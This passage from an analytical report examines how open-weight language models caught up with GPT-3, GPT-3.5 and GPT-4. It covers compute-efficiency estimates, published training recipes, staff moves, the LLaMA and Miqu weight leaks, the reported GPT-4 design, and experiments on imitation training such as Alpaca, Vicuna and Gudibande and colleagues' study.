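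GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the largest of the three savings, the switch to transformers, could not have helped later models catch up with it. The other two together give a saving of about tenfold. That is more than enough to explain how LLaMA 13B matched GPT-3, even without counting any gain from Meta's choice of training text, a factor Gundlach and colleagues left out because the evidence was too uncertain.

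Gundlach later examined a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible on fixed data. The winning entries imply a gain of only 1.6-fold a year. The contest doesn't capture gains from better data or from improvements that help only large models.

### The dispute over faster catch-up

Two studies from late 2025 found faster progress using benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes a straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of compute:

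capability = k × log(compute) + b

The slope, k, measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k within three Llama generations because Meta had trained the different sizes of each generation in much the same way. They then tracked how b rose among the best models. They estimated that the compute requirement fell sixfold each year, with a plausible range from no fall to fiftyfold. The estimates based on the first two Llama generations were about four- or fivefold, while the one based on Llama 3.1 was twentyfold. The researchers could not explain the difference.

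MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a simpler approach. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the essay finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to their compute and release dates. On the median line, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards scores with better data gives a fall of about 60-fold a year.

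These figures and those of Ho and colleagues measure partly different things. The essay is about catching up, so it includes post-training and any help a developer got from stronger existing models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out models that had learned directly from other models. The essay's broader definition is better suited to explaining how open-weight models matched an old flagship.

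Its numbers are unreliable, though. Each line passes through only a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that the method sometimes gives absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Later models are also more likely to have trained on tasks resembling the benchmarks. Some of them reason at length before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to use.

Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. One of its comparisons implies a smaller gain of two- to fivefold a year. In that comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, did far better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives threefold to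 sixtyfold.

### The estimates applied to GPT-3 and GPT-4

The catch-ups provide a rough check. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed at several of these rates, counting from each flagship's release.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | To match GPT-3 in February 2023 | To match GPT-4 in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8.7 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 1.5 × 10²² | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
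| 10-fold | 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 60-fold | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Compute actually used | 7.8 × 10²² (LLaMA 13B) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V2) |

LLaMA 13B implies that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell about 1.7-fold a year. DeepSeek-V2 implies about 14-fold, with a range of 6 to 26 because GPT-4's compute is uncertain. No single rate fits both cases. Meta was not trying to match GPT-3 with as little compute as possible, so a developer with that aim might have used less. Of the open-weight models that approached GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 implies the fastest fall. Qwen2-72B came equally close a month later with three times as much compute, which implies a fall of about fivefold a year.

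The separate gains do not easily account for DeepSeek-V2's twentyfold saving. Mixture-of-experts perhaps saves a factor of two and better text a factor of two to four, which multiply to eight at most. That would be enough only if GPT-4's compute was at the very bottom of Epoch AI's range. The real total is probably lower, because gains overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold gave only 7.9-fold together. Ho and colleagues also mention a rumour that GPT-4 was itself a mixture-of-experts model, in which case DeepSeek gained little from the design. The Chinchilla balance may not explain the saving either, because Hoffmann and colleagues published it more than four months before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so OpenAI could have used it too. The rest of the saving may have come from methods that nobody has measured separately,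 or from what DeepSeek learned from other developers and their models.

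## Know-how as an explanation: publications, staff moves, leaks and copied outputs

Open-weight developers got know-how from publications, people who changed employers, leaks, and the outputs of closed models. Publications mattered most, and every catch-up relied on them. Experienced staff also mattered, most visibly at Mistral AI. No catch-up needed a leak, although one leak gave the public a model better than GPT-3 several months early. In 2023, training on ChatGPT's answers made small models sound like ChatGPT without making them much more capable.

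### Published methods

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but published most of the details of how it was built. Brown and colleagues listed the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for all eight model sizes. In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier concluded that ideas were not a serious bottleneck for developers who wanted to build similar models, because most of the ideas were public.

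The published settings also saved money, since a developer without them has to train many trial models to find good values. Cottier estimated that having them cuts the total compute cost of replicating a model like GPT-3 by 8%, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI based its settings for GPT-NeoX-20B on GPT-3's because it could not afford its own search, and Cottier guessed that this saved about two weeks. Meta relied on the paper even more for OPT-175B, since it was trying to copy GPT-3.

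DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, on the best balance between model size and training text, came out in March 2022. That was too late for OPT-175B, which had finished training in January, and for BLOOM, which BigScience had just started training. Meta used the paper's findings for LLaMA, whose largest version is almost the same size as Chinchilla and was trained on the same amount of text. Meta later ran the same kind of experiment on its own text to plan Llama 3.1. The results pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters, and Meta built one with 405 billion.

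For GPT-3.5, the key publication was OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, also from March 2022, which explained how the company had used human demonstrations and feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. Meta followed the same basic steps for Llama 2-Chat. For Mixtral's chat version, Mistral AI used a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Researchers at Stanford University had published this method about six months before Mixtral's release.

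OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. The technical report left out the model's design, size, training method, compute and data. Meta still matched GPT-4 after about 16 months, compared with 23 for GPT-3, whereas GPT-4 should have taken the longest to match if published recipes had set the pace. Secrecy may still have slowed developers, because they had more money and a stronger commercial motive in 2023 than in 2020, which could have offset its effect. They also knew that GPT-4 was a transformer post-trained with human feedback, and earlier papers had described both the architecture and this kind of post-training.

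### Open software and the OPT logbook

Training a model of GPT-3's size requires software that splits the work across hundreds of processors. Nvidia had offered such software, Megatron-LM, for free since 2019, and the public files included an example script for pretraining a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues used it to help split OPT-175B across processors and to choose the network's starting values. EleutherAI and BigScience also built on Megatron-LM. Cottier ranked open training tools third among the factors that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models.

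Such software helped inexperienced teams most. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner, but Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner.

Training text spread in the same way. Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection, but left out several parts that seemed to make training unstable in trials with a smaller model. Zhang and colleagues at Meta also warned future users that the Pile contained many duplicates.

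Meta published the logbook of the engineers who kept OPT-175B's training running. According to the web page *OPT-175B*, it is 114 pages long and covers a run from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of training methods, reports more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period.

Meta stored the weights as 16-bit numbers to save memory, but very small values round to zero in that format. The software therefore multiplied the model's error by a scaling factor, which it adjusted during training. Training repeatedly became unstable, and when it did, the factor tended to fall to zero while values in the network's last layer rose sharply. The engineers tried a simpler rule for updating the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. They had more success returning to a saved copy from when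 the factor was still at least 1 and continuing with a lower learning rate. Another team that sees the same symptoms can try this fix first.

According to the survey, failures wasted 56% of the total time. The *OPT-175B* page estimates that the job was running for 52% to 59% of the time, which implies a loss of 41% to 48%. The two figures may be based on different amounts of computation. The page uses 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, over a third more than the standard formula gives.

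The logbook probably had little effect on how long open-weight models took to match GPT-3. When Meta released it in May 2022, OPT-175B was already finished and BigScience had been training BLOOM for almost two months. Meta AI said it wanted other researchers to be able to build on its work, and later said it hoped the logbook would help newcomers to the field.

### Knowing that GPT-3 worked

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models. Google and DeepMind had the resources but had lacked conviction. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on DeepMind's Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had already started scaling up its language models and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra organisational push. Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up this work at both companies by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months.

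Attention to GPT-3 grew most after people began posting examples of its writing on Twitter, not when OpenAI published the paper. OpenAI could show through its API that a very large model was worth the money without releasing the weights.

Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. The 90% confidence interval is again 1 to 18 months.

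The evidence for that estimate is mixed. Cottier judged from trends in training compute and one researcher's opinion that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months earlier than expected, and no other developer announced a comparable model for a year. But DeepMind was already working on larger models, and some people at OpenAI worried that a competitor would publish first. If a six-month delay had carried through to Meta, OPT-175B would have come out 29 months after GPT-3 instead of 23.

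Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success leads others to work towards the same thing. One example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. GPT-4 probably had a similar effect, because anyone could use it and see how much better a language model could get, even though OpenAI's report left out details.

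### Team sizes and people who changed employers

Cottier put the core team at 25 people for GPT-3 and 11 for Meta's OPT-175B. Meta had a published design to copy and public software to start from, which may explain why it needed fewer people. It still needed rare skills. According to Rethink Priorities, the core team for such a model needed at least two years of collective experience in training models with billions of parameters, including expertise in efficiency and debugging.

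EleutherAI may have had the talent to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the compute. Sid Black, the lead contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that this was true. Cottier considered this overconfident because the group had never faced the problems of a training run that large. Cottier still thought the group would have had a more than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough compute from the start.

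Mistral AI is the clearest case of people bringing know-how from other labs. One of its three founders, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind and had co-written the Chinchilla paper. The other two, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta and had co-written the LLaMA paper. In all, the Mixtral paper lists four of LLaMA's 14 authors, along with Teven Le Scao, the first author of the BLOOM paper.

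Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, about five months after the company was founded, and Mixtral less than three months later. A team still learning to train large models would probably have taken much longer. But the founders had gained their experience at Meta and DeepMind, so the fact that Mixtral matched GPT-3.5 is not evidence that OpenAI's secrets had spread.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that nobody on the DeepSeek-V2 team had come back from overseas, so by his account the company managed without hiring from the leading American laboratories. Its researchers could still learn from published papers and other developers' open-weight models.

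Epoch AI doubts that staff moves help developers with less compute much, since researchers also leave them for developers with more. It found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

### Leaked weights

Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the Rethink Priorities study because they did not seem to have contributed to the spread of GPT-3-like models by late 2022. Two security specialists at Anthropic could not think of a case of someone stealing such a model, though a fully successful theft might never be discovered.

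The first important leak came a few months later, on March 3, 2023, when someone posted a download link for LLaMA on the anonymous message board 4chan, a week after Meta announced the model. Copies spread quickly. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then publicly available. Meta defended its policy of approving researchers case by case as a balance between responsibility and openness.

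If unauthorised copies count, the leak shortens one of the lags behind GPT-3. It let anyone download a clearly better model 33 months after GPT-3, four and a half months before the official release of Llama 2. But it did not affect how long it took to build such a model, because Meta had already built it.

Within nine days of the leak, an outside programmer had LLaMA running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer. Six days later, another got it to run at a practical speed on an ordinary MacBook by storing each parameter in four bits. These projects made open-weight models much easier to use, but Meta and Mistral AI themselves trained the models that matched GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

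In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Mistral AI had made the original by retraining Llama 2, whose weights were already public. Some enthusiasts compared Miqu to GPT-4, but their comparisons were too narrow to show that it matched GPT-4. Miqu also appeared seven weeks after Mixtral, too late to affect how long open-weight models took to match GPT-3.5.

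### The leaked design of GPT-4

Unlike leaked weights, which give people a working model, a leaked method only helps those who can afford to use it. In June 2023, the programmer George Hotz said that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model. The analyst Dylan Patel published a fuller account in July. According to his account, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active for any token, and each layer had 16 experts, two of which were used per token. He also reported that OpenAI had trained the model on roughly 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI did not confirm any of this.

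The figures are at least plausible. By the standard formula, they imply this much training compute:

6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is very close to Epoch AI's central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵, but the agreement is not independent support if Epoch AI relied on the same reports.

The leak does not seem to have been essential, because Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 without using the leaked design. Meta chose a dense network instead, to keep training stable. Meta might have learned from the leak how much text and compute to use, but it also had its own experiments to guide it.

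Developers did not need the GPT-4 leak to learn about mixture-of-experts. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2 both used the design and came out after the leak, but Google researchers had published a version in 2020 that used two experts per token, as Mixtral does. Meta had released mixture-of-experts models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters in 2021, as Zhang and colleagues mention in the OPT paper. DeepSeek-V2 also differs from the reported GPT-4 design, since each of its mixture-of-experts layers picks six experts from 160 and always uses two more. Still, the public evidence cannot rule out that the leak made developers more confident that the approach would work at GPT-4's scale.

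### A leaked opinion

On May 4, 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The document, the best-known leak of that year, contained no weights or training method. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had posted it inside Google in early April.

Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models. Since the LLaMA leak, outsiders had been making improved versions of Meta's model for about $100 each. Many used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of adjustments. Sernau wrote that the best of these models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT, and that secrecy was pointless while senior researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors.

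The document was one employee's opinion, and SemiAnalysis said it disagreed. Nobody could have built a model from it. Its claim about ChatGPT relied on cheap chatbots whose developers had trained them on answers from ChatGPT or similar models.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Imitation training means training a model on text generated by a stronger one. Meta's release of LLaMA made this cheap to try, because it gave researchers a good base model that lacked only post-training.

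Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described one of the first attempts to train an open-weight model on a closed model's outputs, at Stanford University. They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these for three hours, for less than $100. Five student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

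With 179 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on Alpaca's share of wins is about seven percentage points. The student authors were also judging their own model. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than the model it had learned from. In one example, it named the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania.

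LMSYS released Vicuna on March 30, 2023. Its developers trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, which cost around $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, with up to ten points for each, and gave Vicuna a total of 638 and ChatGPT 693. The developers therefore claimed more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

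That percentage is easy to misread because Vicuna's score depended on which model it was paired with. GPT-4 marked the answers in pairs, and Vicuna's total for the same 80 questions ranged from 638 when paired with ChatGPT to 704 when paired with Alpaca. That 66-point range is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. LMSYS also noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and coding, areas where Vicuna was weak.

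### The imitation experiment

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested how much ability imitation training transfers. Seven of its eight authors had built Koala, one of the chatbots that Sernau cited as evidence. The team trained base models of three sizes, up to LLaMA 13B, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted publicly.

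About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The prompts excluded coding, because ordinary raters could not reliably judge it.

Benchmarks gave a very different result. On general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the models trained on broad ChatGPT conversations scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Adding more conversations did not help, while using a larger base model did. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, in per cent:

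| Base model | No imitation training | Broad ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT examples resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. For the last column, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the test. Trained on these, the 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Imitation could therefore transfer a specific skill, but training on broad conversations did not transfer ChatGPT's general knowledge.

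The raters seem to have been responding to style. The experiment measured how closely each model's answers resembled ChatGPT's, and used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough upper limit:

| Measure | LLaMA | After 150 million tokens of imitation | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
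| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

A model trained on ChatGPT's outputs could sound as confident as ChatGPT while getting the facts wrong, and raters without expert knowledge often missed the errors. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as the judge, which is another reason to doubt Vicuna's result.

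Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged some limits of their study. ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap. They tried only simple copying and did not use ChatGPT to rank answers for reinforcement learning. Their largest base model had 13 billion parameters, and they expected imitation to work much better with a stronger one.

### Later evidence on copied outputs

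Later results support that expectation. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, which learned partly from GPT-4, slightly outscored the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Arena. Its base model was five times larger than any in the experiment, and it was trained on preferences as well as copied answers. The many specialised models that beat GPT-3.5 at mathematics or programming also fit the finding that narrow imitation works.

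The strongest evidence that copying can transfer real ability came in 2025, after open-weight models had matched all three GPT models. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. According to Epoch AI, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on the science test GPQA, against 71.5% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA. Small models can apparently learn a stronger model's method of solving mathematical problems more easily than its knowledge of science.

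According to Epoch AI, this kind of training used about 4 billion tokens. That is 27 times the largest amount in the 2023 experiment, and the outputs included long chains of reasoning. The 2023 finding therefore applies to small sets of chat answers and weak base models, but not to imitation in general.

As far as the public record shows, open-weight models did not need copied outputs to catch up. OPT-175B and BLOOM were base models trained on text that predated ChatGPT. Meta paid people to produce the post-training data for Llama 2-Chat and generated most of the examples for Llama 3.1 405B with its own models. Mistral AI did not disclose where Mixtral's post-training data came from. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its Claude models, but that does not establish that DeepSeek-V2 was trained on GPT-4's outputs in 2024.
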